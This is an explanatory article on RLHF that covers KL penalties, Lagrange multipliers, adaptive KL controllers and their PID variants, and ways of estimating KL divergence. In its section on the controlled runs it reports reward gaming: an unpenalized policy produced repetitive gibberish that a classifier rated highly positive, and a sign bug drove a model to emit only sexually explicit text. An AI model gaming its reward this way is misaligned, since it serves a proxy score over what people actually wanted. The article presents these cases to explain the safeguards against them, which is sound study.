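# Adaptive KL controllers and Lagrange multipliers in RLHF for language models

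## Background: penalties, constraints and multipliers in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers collect human judgments of a model's responses, train a second model to predict those judgments as a numerical score, and then train the language model to raise the score. Because the score only approximates what people want, developers usually subtract a penalty from it for moving far from the starting model, and sometimes another for harmful output.

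Each penalty needs a weight. In the simplest setup, the developer chooses it before training and keeps it fixed. Adaptive KL controllers and Lagrange multiplier methods adjust the weight during training, based on how far the model has drifted from the reference model or how harmful its responses are.

### The three steps of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set out the version of RLHF that became standard. The researchers started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of internet text, and hired 40 contractors to label data. The contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next the contractors ranked alternative responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, using 33,000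 prompts. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its responses scored higher with the reward model, using 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. Labelers preferred the largest resulting model to the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time.

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is a policy π, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y to a prompt x. The reference model π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.

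The reward model turns comparisons into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of choice. If two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A reward gap of 1 means a 73% chance of preference, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training picks the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that only differences in reward matter, because adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice. A developer therefore cannot judge from a raw score of 3 whether a response is good, and can only compare it with the scores of other responses to that prompt.

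The algorithm in the last step is usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the reward model scores the finished text. A helper network, the critic, predicts the score to expect. The gap between outcome and prediction gives each token an advantage, positive if things went better than expected. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the rest, within limits. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the quantity to be maximized, averaged over tokens, as

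min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With ε = 0.2, a good token earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. This clipping limits how far the policy moves in one update. It does not limit how far the policy moves over a whole run, because many small steps in one direction add up.

Overoptimization is the stage at which a higher reward-model score goes with lower true quality. The reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons, so it rates some responses too highly, and optimizing strongly for its score pushes the policy toward those responses. The usual defence is to keep the policy near the reference model, which requires a measure of how far apart the two are.

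### KL divergence

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ],

with the sum running over all possible responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then KL = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. If the policy had not changed, both logarithms would be zero and so would the divergence.

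Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511 instead of 0.368, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it "KL distance". RLHF puts the policy first. Lambert explains in *Regularization* that this order produces a large penalty when the policy gives high probability to responses that the reference model considers unlikely. Raising a response's probability from 1% under the reference model to 50% under the policy gives a divergence of 1.61 nats, while cutting it from 50% to 1% gives only 0.64 nats.

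The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over responses drawn from the policy. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, but a training run can estimate the average by sampling responses and scoring each one under both models.

### The penalized objective

The standard RLHF objective subtracts the divergence from the reward:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the expected reward over prompts and the policy's responses. The KL coefficient β sets how much expected reward must rise per added nat of KL divergence for the objective to improve. In the two-response example, let A have reward 1 and B reward 0. Moving from 50/50 to 90/10 raises expected reward by 0.4 and adds 0.368 nats, so the objective rises by 0.032 at β = 1 and falls by 0.336 at β = 2.

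This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by exp(r/β), and rescale.

The proof starts by taking logarithms of the formula, which gives r = β · (log π* − log π₀ + log Z). Substituting this for r turns the objective, for one prompt, into β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*.

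Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls the solution the "reward-tilted reference". In the example the size of the tilt depends on β as follows.

| β | Probability of A (and expected reward) | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.328 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.693 |

A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small β puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring response. In both cases, a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability. The formula describes an ideal policy that can't be computed in practice, because Z is a sum over every possible response. PPO only approximates this policy, which is one reason two runs with the same β can produce different policies.

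### From penalty to constraint

A developer can also state the same wish as a limit:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ δ,

where δ is a budget in nats. The textbook way to solve such a problem is to fold the constraint into the objective with a weight that is zero or positive, the Lagrange multiplier. The combined expression is the Lagrangian:

L(π, β) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · ( KL(π ‖ π₀) − δ ).

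Multiplying out the bracket gives the penalized objective plus βδ, which does not depend on the policy. For any given β, the same policy therefore maximizes both the Lagrangian and the penalized objective, so the KL coefficient is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the KL divergence not exceed δ.

*ARES* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images, works through the conditions under which some β (κ in the paper) corresponds exactly to the budget the developer asked for. Expected reward is linear in the response probabilities, the set of policies within the budget is convex, and the reference model lies strictly inside that set because its divergence from itself is zero. The constrained problem and its Lagrangian version therefore have the same solution for the right multiplier. At that solution, either the policy uses the whole budget or the multiplier is zero.

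The example shows both cases. A budget of 0.05 nats corresponds to β of about 1.54. A budget of 0.7 nats has no effect, because always answering A comes to only 0.693 nats. The policy can collect the full reward without reaching the limit, so the right weight is zero. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves the same two results for a different divergence, between distributions over perspectives.

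These arguments assume the policy can assign any probabilities. A real policy is a neural network, and Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) note in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that the problem is no longer concave in the network's parameters. The match between β and δ is then a good guide to what to expect in a training run, but it is no longer guaranteed.

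### Fixing a price or fixing a quantity

The choice between a penalty and a constraint matters because nobody knows in advance which penalty weight would give the same policy as the constraint. A fixed β sets how much reward is deducted per nat of KL divergence, but it doesn't directly set how far the policy drifts. To set the drift directly, one specifies a KL budget and then has to find the β that meets it.

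A fixed β and a fixed KL budget respond differently when the reward scale changes. Suppose a new reward model doubles every score, so that A is worth 2. With β still at 1.54, the optimal policy's divergence more than triples, from 0.05 to 0.17 nats. Under a budget of 0.05 nats, the policy stays the same and β doubles to 3.08. (Adding a constant to all the scores has no such effect, because Z absorbs it.) There is therefore little reason to expect a β that works well for one reward model to suit the next.

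A KL budget needs a good justification, because the method will enforce whatever number the developer sets. A developer who sets 0.05 nats where 0.5 would have been safe gives up reward unnecessarily. The multiplier at the solution shows how much the limit reduces the reward, since it equals the extra expected reward per nat that a slightly larger budget would bring. At β = 1.54, raising the budget by 0.01 nats would add about 0.015 to the expected reward.

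Neither version improves the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects to KL control in general on the grounds that it still maximizes a flawed score, only within a smaller region. The paper calls the KL term "a last-resort hedge", which limits the damage without repairing its cause. That seems right, and it is a reason to expect only modest benefits from even a perfectly tuned KL weight.

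### Finding the weight during training

Since the right multiplier is unknown, training has to search for it. The basic rule is the same whatever the constraint. Let C be the measured quantity, d its threshold and λ the multiplier. After each measurement,

λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (C − d) ),

where η is a step size. If C is above the threshold, the weight rises in proportion to the excess, and if C is below, the weight falls. The floor at zero is there because a negative weight would pay the policy for breaking the limit. Bista describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation".

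In the example, KL is the constrained quantity and β is the weight. β starts at 1, with a budget of 0.05 nats and η = 5. The optimal policy at β = 1 has a divergence of 0.111, which is 0.061 over budget, so β rises to 1.30. The divergence then falls to 0.068, and β rises to 1.40. The steps shrink as the excess shrinks, and β settles at 1.54. The adaptive KL controller uses a similar rule, but multiplies β by a factor instead of adding to it.

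The constraint can also limit something other than drift. In safety training, it often limits the average output of a cost model, which scores how harmful a response is. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes this limit on the average as a relaxation of the original aim of keeping the cost of the model's outputs within a threshold. In these setups, β usually stays fixed while λ adapts. The best policy for a given λ is again a tilted reference model, with r − λc in place of r, where c is the cost. If there are several constraints, each needs its own multiplier. For instance, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives each spending budget its own multiplier on the probability of overspending.

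The worked example assumed that the policy reached its optimum after every change of weight, which for a language model would require a full training run each time. Primal-dual training instead alternates between updating the policy (the primal variable) for one or a few steps toward higher reward under the current penalty, and updating the multiplier (the dual variable) for one step based on the latest constraint violation. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a compact example with Pythia-70m, a small language model. Each round updates the multiplier from the measured cost, keeps it between zero and a fixed maximum, and then runs one PPO update on the reward minus the multiplier times the cost.

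The alternation searches for a saddle point, a pair of policy and multiplier at which changing only the policy cannot raise the Lagrangian and changing only the multiplier cannot lower it. The two updates push the Lagrangian in opposite directions, and each changes the optimum the other is moving toward. Li and colleagues stress that, as a result, the policy at the end of training (the last iterate) can keep circling the solution even while the average of all policies visited during training approaches it. The general guarantees for standard primal-dual methods cover that average, but developers deploy the last iterate.

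## The adaptive KL controller step by step

An adaptive KL controller is a rule that runs once per policy update. It compares the measured KL divergence with a target, raises β if the divergence is too high, and lowers β if it is too low. RLHF developers adapted their controller from a similar rule in the 2017 paper that introduced PPO. The PPO rule limits how much the policy changes in each update, whereas the RLHF controller limits how far the policy moves from a fixed reference model over the course of training.

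### Doubling and halving in the original PPO paper

PPO began as a simplification of an earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which puts a hard limit on the KL divergence of each update. TRPO uses a limit because no single penalty weight works well across problems, or even from start to finish on one problem. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted something easier to optimize than a hard limit. Their main proposal was clipping. Their alternative was a KL penalty whose weight adjusts itself. After each update, the algorithm measures the divergence d between the policy before the update and the policy after it, and then applies two tests:

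- if d < target / 1.5, halve β
- if d > target × 1.5, double β

Between those bounds, β stays the same. With a target of 0.01 nats, β changes only when an update moves the policy by less than 0.0067 nats or more than 0.015. Schulman and colleagues chose the constants 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and found that performance did not depend much on either. The starting value of β also mattered little, which makes sense because five doublings are enough to correct a β that is 32 times too small.

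"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared these options on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping did best, averaging 0.82 at its best setting. The adaptive penalty averaged 0.74 at its best target, barely better than the 0.72 of the best fixed β. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39.

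The important detail for RLHF is that the 2017 rule measures KL divergence from the policy just before each update. Like PPO's clipping, it therefore limits how much the policy changes in each update, but not how much it changes over the whole of training.

### Measuring from the reference model instead

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) moved the baseline to the reference model. The OpenAI team fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were to continue a book excerpt by 24 tokens, either in a positive and happy tone or with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

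The KL penalty had an unusually large role in the style tasks. The researchers asked labelers to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

They adapted β because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare. PPO only approximates the optimal policy for a given β, and where a run ends up depends partly on chance. If one model scores higher than another but also has twice the KL divergence, the higher score may only reflect the extra divergence.

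Their solution was to fix the target and let β vary:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β ← β · (1 + K · e), with K = 0.1.

The error e is the relative distance from the target. The clip function replaces values above 0.2 with 0.2 and values below −0.2 with −0.2. The constant gain K sets how strongly β responds to the error.

Suppose the target is 6 nats. If the measured divergence is 6.6 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. The error reaches its clip limit at 7.2 nats, so any divergence of 7.2 nats or more raises β by 2%. Similarly, any divergence of 4.8 nats or less lowers β by 2%. Unlike the 2017 rule, this one adjusts β whenever the divergence differs from the target, and its largest step is 2% instead of a factor of two.

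Clipping the error makes sense because the measured KL is a noisy average over a batch of sampled responses. The relative error can't fall below −1, because a true KL divergence can't be negative, but it has no upper limit, so without clipping one unusual batch could multiply β several times over.

### What the controlled runs showed

Ziegler and colleagues set the target at 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 nats for positive ones. Over 24 tokens, that is 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. They used 8 nats in a preliminary experiment with a smaller model. For summarization, they fixed β instead of using the controller, setting it to 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

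After training on 5,000 human comparisons, labelers preferred the fine-tuned model to the original in 88% of comparisons on positive tone and 86% on description. Models trained on 20,000 comparisons did about equally well, winning 52% and 53% of the time against the 5,000-comparison models. The controller makes that result easier to interpret because it used the same target divergence for all the models on a given task, so no group had an advantage from drifting further. The evaluation did not compare controlled runs with fixed-β runs, so it provides no evidence that adapting β improves the model.

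The preliminary experiment estimated the highest reward a policy can get at a given KL divergence from the reference model. The researchers could estimate this because the reward was a known function, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews that scored how positive a text was. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by exp(r/β), as in the tilted-reference formula. They then plotted reward against KL to get a frontier, and compared PPO with it. After 2 million continuations, the length of their main runs, PPO was still well below the frontier, and longer training closed most of the gap. This fits the complaint about seeds, because a policy that hasn't yet reached the optimum can have almost any divergence.

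Reward kept rising with KL beyond the range where the researchers could practically estimate the frontier. The number of samples needed grows roughly as e^KL, which is about 400 at 6 nats and 22,000 at 10. The text became less natural as the reward rose.

Removing the penalty produced gibberish. The policy continued three unrelated story openings with the same text, which included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this output 99.97% likely to be positive. Replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness gave more varied gibberish with about the same score.

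A bug in the same project showed the limits of the penalty. It reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL term, so training pursued negative sentiment while still pulling the policy toward natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to produce only that, however innocent the prompt. The text remained fluent throughout. Keeping a policy near its reference model protects the language, but a bad reward can still do a great deal of damage within the distance the penalty allows.

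### The released code

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) documents the code that OpenAI released with the paper, and reproduces its learning curves on the style tasks. The code writes the update slightly differently:

β ← β · ( 1 + clip(KL/target − 1, −0.2, 0.2) · n / horizon ),

where n is the number of responses in the batch. For the style tasks, β starts at 0.15, the target is 6 and the horizon is 10,000. (Hugging Face used the target of 6 for both tasks, although the paper gives 10 for positive tone.) The paper's batch size for these tasks was 1,024, so n/horizon = 0.1024, which is the gain of about 0.1 in the published formula.

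Dividing by a horizon makes the controller's speed depend on how many responses it has processed, and hardly at all on how they are split into batches. With batches of 512, the gain halves to 0.051, but there are twice as many updates. Very large batches can disable the controller. If a developer leaves the horizon at 10,000 and raises the batch size to 50,000 responses, the gain becomes 5, and a saturated negative error multiplies β by 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0. After that, β stays at zero because each update only multiplies it.

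In each cycle, the policy generates a batch of responses, and the reward model scores them. For every token, the code takes the log probability under the policy minus the log probability under the reference model. It subtracts β times that difference from the token's reward and adds the reward model's score at the last token. PPO then updates the policy, and the controller uses the batch's average KL to set β for the next batch.

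Hugging Face gives an example with a three-token response. After one training step, the differences are −0.332, −0.043 and 0.635, which sum to about 0.26. With β at 0.15, the penalty lowers a score of 0.4 by 0.039. The first two tokens receive a small bonus because they are now less likely under the policy than under the reference model, and the third is penalized because it is more likely.

Hugging Face's description of the controller refers to the divergence from the "previous policy", which would make it the same as the 2017 rule. The token example, however, compares the policy with the reference model. The documentation for *AdaptiveKLController*, PyTorch's version of the rule, likewise specifies the divergence between the newest policy and the initial one. Estimating that divergence from samples, and the errors this introduces, is a separate problem.

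### How fast β can move

With a gain of 0.1024 and the error at its limit, each update multiplies β by 1.0205 or 0.9795. Doubling β takes about 34 updates, or 35,000 responses. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million responses, or about 1,950 updates, enough for β to double or halve more than fifty times. The controller is quick relative to a whole run, but it may be slow relative to the policy, which can drift several nats in a few dozen updates.

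The difficulty appears at the start of training, when the policy is a copy of the reference model, so the KL is zero and the error is at its lower limit. The controller therefore weakens the penalty at the maximum rate until the KL reaches 4.8 nats. β falls from 0.15 to 0.122 after 10 updates at this rate, to 0.053 after 50 and to 0.019 after 100.

Between 4.8 and 6 nats, β falls more slowly, but it keeps falling until the policy crosses the target. The penalty is then at its weakest so far, and the policy is still moving away from the reference model. The controller can strengthen the penalty by at most 2% per update, so some overshoot is hard to avoid unless the policy learns slowly.

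Hugging Face's reproduction had a large overshoot, though the main cause was different. In one run with GPT-2 XL, a larger model, the divergence peaked at 17.5 nats. The researchers traced the problem to Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes. PyTorch's Adam handles a small stabilizing constant differently from the TensorFlow version in OpenAI's code, so it takes bigger steps early in training. After two passes of training, the policy had moved about six times as far, measured by approximate KL, as it did with the TensorFlow version.

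When the divergence is 17.5 nats, nearly three times a target of 6, the controller raises β by only 2% per update. Without the clip, it would raise β by about 20%. Adjusting β this slowly is a poor way to compensate for an optimizer that takes oversized steps, and fixing the optimizer worked better.

### A "proportional" controller that integrates

Ziegler and colleagues called their rule a "log-space proportional controller". A proportional controller sets its output from the present error alone, like a heater whose power depends on how far the room is below the desired temperature. An integral controller uses the sum of all past errors.

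The RLHF rule belongs to the integral kind. Taking logarithms of the update gives

log β (next) = log β (now) + log(1 + K·e) ≈ log β (now) + K·e,

because log(1 + x) is close to x when x is small, and here x never exceeds about 0.02. Applying the update T times gives

log β (after T updates) ≈ log β (at the start) + K · (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T).

The change in log β is proportional to the error, which explains the name. But β itself, which affects the policy, depends on the accumulated error.

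If the divergence settles exactly on target, the error is zero and β stops changing, so the controller can hold any β that the task requires without anyone having worked it out beforehand. A truly proportional rule would return β to a preset baseline whenever the error vanished, so it would hold the target only if that baseline happened to be right.

The drawback is that past errors stay in the sum until opposite errors cancel them. Fifty updates at the lower limit add −10, which takes fifty updates at the upper limit to cancel. Low divergence early in training, when training has only just begun, therefore counts as much as later evidence that the penalty is too strong. A developer could avoid most of this by holding β fixed until the divergence first comes near the target.

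### The same thing as a Lagrange multiplier, almost

The background section gave the general rule for a multiplier: add a step size times the violation, and stop at zero. Inside the clip limits, the controller's update expands to

β ← β + (K·β / target) · (KL − target).

This update is the multiplier rule with the target as the constraint threshold and a step size of K·β/target. In an appendix to *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) observe that KL minus the target is exactly the gradient for such a multiplier, so the coefficient changes as a multiplier would. The controller's update matches that gradient exactly in direction but only loosely in size, because the controller rescales and clips it.

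The step size scales with β, so it is 0.0026 at β = 0.15 and twice that at β = 0.3. Because the steps are relative, the controller works equally well whether the right β is 0.03 or 3. An additive rule needs a step size matched to the problem. Setting η = 5 worked in the two-response example, but here it would lower β by 30 in the first update, taking it to its floor.

Relative steps also make the controller's behavior independent of the scale of the reward. If a developer multiplies every reward and the initial β by ten, the run is unchanged except that β is ten times larger throughout. With an additive rule, the developer would also have to change the step size.

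Because of the clip, the controller responds the same way to a 20% violation as to a 200% violation, whereas a plain multiplier would respond more strongly to the larger one. The controller therefore behaves like a multiplier near the target but changes the KL coefficient at a fixed rate further away.

Repeated multiplication by a positive factor also never brings β exactly to zero. When the limit doesn't bind, the correct multiplier is zero, and the controller can only approach it by steady decay. The word "target" can be misleading, because the controller cannot push the divergence up to 6 nats. It can only reduce the penalty. If optimizing the reward doesn't raise the divergence that far, β keeps shrinking and the divergence stays where it is. Moskovitz and colleagues more accurately describe the target as effectively an upper limit.

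Their own settings show that the starting value can matter. They began with β at 0.2 and a target of 0.5, and trained for 128,000 steps in 100 rounds of 1,280. If the controller runs once per round with a gain of 0.1, it can only bring β to between 0.027 and 1.45 by the end. If the correct β lies outside that range, training will finish before the controller reaches it. The PPO paper's reassurance about the starting value applied to a rule that could double or halve β at every update.

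### Which β goes with which target?

A developer can estimate where β should settle under a simplifying assumption. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. In the exponent of the Gaussian, this adds a term r/β, and completing the square gives

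−(r − μ)² / (2σ²) + r/β = −(r − μ − σ²/β)² / (2σ²) + a constant.

The rewards are still Gaussian with the same standard deviation, but their mean has moved up by σ²/β. For two Gaussians with equal σ, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ². The reweighting depends on a response only through its reward, so the divergence between the policies equals the divergence between the reward distributions:

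KL = (σ²/β)² / (2σ²) = σ² / (2β²).

Solving for the coefficient gives β = σ / √(2·KL). For a target of 6 nats and σ = 1, β is 1/√12, or about 0.29. Expected reward then rises by σ²/β = σ·√(2·KL), or 3.46 standard deviations.

| Target KL | β if σ = 0.5 | β if σ = 1 | β if σ = 2 | Reward gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.144 | 0.289 | 0.577 | 3.46 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 4.00 |
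| 10 | 0.112 | 0.224 | 0.447 | 4.47 |

Reward grows with the square root of the divergence. Going from 6 to 10 nats uses 67% more KL and yields 29% more reward.

The right β is proportional to σ, as in the earlier example of doubled rewards. If β stays at 0.289 while σ doubles, the optimal policy's divergence rises from 6 to 24 nats. The controller would correct this by itself, but it takes at least 34 updates to double β.

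Ziegler and colleagues reduced the problem by rescaling each reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over samples from the reference model. Using σ = 1 in the formula is still not quite justified, because the rescaling covers all prompts together and part of the variance comes from differences between prompts. For example, a cheerful excerpt scores well whatever follows it. Only the variation among responses to the same prompt affects the policy. If half the variance lies between prompts, σ within a typical prompt is 0.71, and a KL target of 6 needs a β of 0.20.

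During training, the code also normalizes the rewards in each minibatch by dividing them by their standard deviation. This one does not change the trade-off between the score and the KL penalty, because it scales their sum.

Prompts also differ in how much the reward varies across their responses, but the controller applies the same β to all of them. Suppose half the prompts have a reward variance of 0.25 and the other half a variance of 1.75. At β = 0.289, the average divergence is on target at 6 nats, but the first group diverges by 1.5 nats and the second by 10.5. The target constrains only the average, so prompts with higher reward variance account for most of the divergence.

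With σ = 1, the formula gives an optimal divergence of 22 nats at the starting β of 0.15, so the initial penalty is too weak for the code's own target. After 50 saturated updates, β is 0.053 and the optimal divergence is about 176 nats. The policy overshoots toward that value but will not reach it. Raising β from there to 0.289 takes 83 updates at the maximum rate.

A figure such as 176 nats is unrealistic because it implies rewards almost 19 standard deviations above the mean, and no real reward distribution stays Gaussian that far out. The fixed β of 0.03 for Reddit summaries would give 556 nats, which is even less realistic for summaries of at most 75 tokens. The formula is a reasonable guide to the order of magnitude near the targets that Ziegler and colleagues chose, which are 3 to 5 standard deviations out. However, it describes the optimum, and PPO fell short of the optimum in their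 frontier experiment.

### Variants

Several libraries have copied the rule. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* takes the same three settings as OpenAI's code: an initial coefficient, a target and a horizon. Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, included a version in RL4LMs, their library for training language models with reinforcement learning. The RL4LMs source code drops the horizon, fixes the gain at 0.1 and uses 0.2 as the clip limit.

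A short demonstration at the end of that file shows the effect of the clip. β and the target are both set to 0.1, and the controller receives divergences of −0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A true divergence is never negative, but an estimate from samples can be. β goes to 0.098, then to 0.09996, then to 0.10196. Because of the clip, readings of three and four times the target both raise β by 2%. The first rise leaves β slightly below 0.1 because it is 2% of the already reduced value.

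Other designs borrow more from control engineering, such as the PID controller, which combines a proportional term, an integral term and a derivative term that responds to how fast the error is changing. Lambert traces its use on penalty multipliers to a 2020 paper by Stooke and colleagues on constrained reinforcement learning. Lambert also notes that most recent language model recipes have gone back to a small fixed β or to none.

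Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, applies a PID rule to β in an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and videos by calling tools, for example to zoom in or track an object. The rule is

β ← clip( β · [ 1 + 0.30·e + 0.05·I + 0.10·(e − e_previous) ], 0.001, 100 ),

where e is the divergence minus its target and I is the running sum of errors. The target is 0.15 nats per token, in the middle of a corridor from 0.10 to 0.20 that the divergence should stay within. Several safeguards surround the rule:

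- I can't go beyond 5 in either direction. Engineers call this anti-windup, because it stops a long run of one-sided errors from building up a sum that takes ages to unwind.
- The derivative term is off for the first 100 steps, so that the initial jump in KL does not jolt β.
- The controller works from a smoothed KL, a moving average that gives 90% of the weight to its previous value.

Zhou also divides the error by the target, so the same gains suit different base models. A divergence of 0.20 then gives an error of 0.33, and the first term alone raises β by 10% in one step, while the original controller never raises it by more than 2%.

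The names of the terms are again misleading, because β multiplies the whole bracket and each term is therefore added to a running sum in log β. The "proportional" term becomes the sum of past errors, which the 2019 controller already had. The "integral" term becomes a sum of sums. The "derivative" term becomes the sum of successive changes in the error, which equals the current error minus the first one. This gives β a part that responds to the current error and disappears when the error does, which the 2019 controller lacks. That should reduce overshoot, because the penalty eases as soon as the divergence starts to fall.

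The sum of sums has the opposite effect. When I is at its limit of 5, it raises β by 25% per step even if the divergence is exactly on target, and it keeps pushing β up until negative errors bring I back down. This design therefore needs the cap on I and the bounds on β. At the start of training, when the divergence is zero and the scaled error is −1, the rule would take β from 1 to its floor of 0.001 in about ten steps.

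Zhou chose the gains to keep overshoot below 10% and reports that the PID rule settles faster and overshoots less than purely proportional updates. While the model continued learning from unlabeled test questions, the median divergence was about 0.16 and the 95th percentile about 0.19, both inside the corridor. Accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5% within 8,000 updates. Without KL control, the divergence passed 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. This is good evidence for some KL control in that setting, but it does not show that the PID rule was needed, because the comparison was with no control. A fixed β or the 2019 controller might have done as well.

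In that test-time phase, the penalty measures divergence from a slow-moving average of the policy's recent versions. The average follows the policy, so the penalty limits the speed of drift but not the total distance, much as the 2017 rule did. Zhou also describes a limit of 0.2 on the divergence from the frozen fine-tuned model. Only a limit of that kind can keep the policy near its starting point over a long deployment.

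## How the KL divergence is measured, and what goes wrong

The adaptive controller acts on an estimate of the KL divergence, so if the estimate is inaccurate, the controller holds the wrong quantity at its target. Even when the estimate is accurate, the penalty can push the policy in the wrong direction.

### From token probabilities to an estimate

A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the response's log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. The difference between the two models' log probabilities for a sampled response is therefore the sum of the differences at each token.

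In the three-token example from Hugging Face, the prompt is "usually" and the response is ", he would".

| Token | Log probability, reference model | Log probability, policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.321 | −3.653 | −0.332 |
| he | −4.998 | −5.041 | −0.043 |
| would | −3.869 | −3.234 | 0.635 |
| Whole response | −12.188 | −11.927 | 0.261 |

The policy is e^0.261, or about 1.30, times as likely as the reference model to write this response. The log ratio of 0.261 comes from a single sample, and estimating the KL divergence requires averaging the log ratio over many samples.

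The Gaussian model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the noise in the measured KL. In that model, the log ratio of the two probabilities is r/β minus a constant, so its standard deviation is σ/β, which equals √(2·KL). At a KL of 6 nats, the standard deviation is 3.46 nats for one response and 0.11 nats for the average of 1,024 responses. Noise of 0.11 nats changes β by about 0.2% per update, which is harmless. With 64 responses, the noise rises to 0.43 nats.

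### Schulman's three estimators

*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three formulas for estimating the KL by averaging over the samples. In these formulas, w is π₀(y|x)/π(y|x), the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Schulman tested them on two normal distributions, first close together and then further apart. The table gives each formula's bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true KL.

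| Estimator | Formula | Bias at 0.005 nats | Std. dev. at 0.005 nats | Bias at 0.5 nats | Std. dev. at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log w | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | ½(log w)² | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | w − 1 − log w | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

k1 is the plain log difference. It is right on average, but when the distributions are close, nearly half the samples are negative and they mostly cancel. k2 is never negative and much less noisy, at the cost of a bias that grows with the divergence. k3 adds w − 1 to k1. Under the policy, w averages exactly 1, so the addition introduces no bias, and because log w never exceeds w − 1, k3 is never negative either.

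Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator" than k2. It is better than k1 only when the divergence is small. For normal distributions like Schulman's, k3 becomes noisier than k1 above about 0.63 nats. At 6 nats, the standard deviation is 3.5 nats for k1 and about 400 for k3, because w becomes very large whenever the policy writes something to which the reference model assigns a much higher probability than the policy does.

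Amini, Vieira and Cotterell observed this in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), using a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 ± 0.16 nats, while k3 applied to whole responses gave 6.28 ± 2.54. The lower k3 average came from numerical instability in computing w. Applying k3 token by token is safer because the divergence at a single token is usually a fraction of a nat.

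Amini and colleagues' estimator still samples the response, but at each position it computes the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. Its estimate can't be negative, and it was 6.76 ± 0.11. They then trained 18 models with the new estimator's gradient and 18 with the ordinary sampled gradient, at values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. Models trained with the new estimator made up 76% of those with the best trade-offs between reward and KL. The method uses more memory because it needs the full distributions of both the policy and the reference model at every token.

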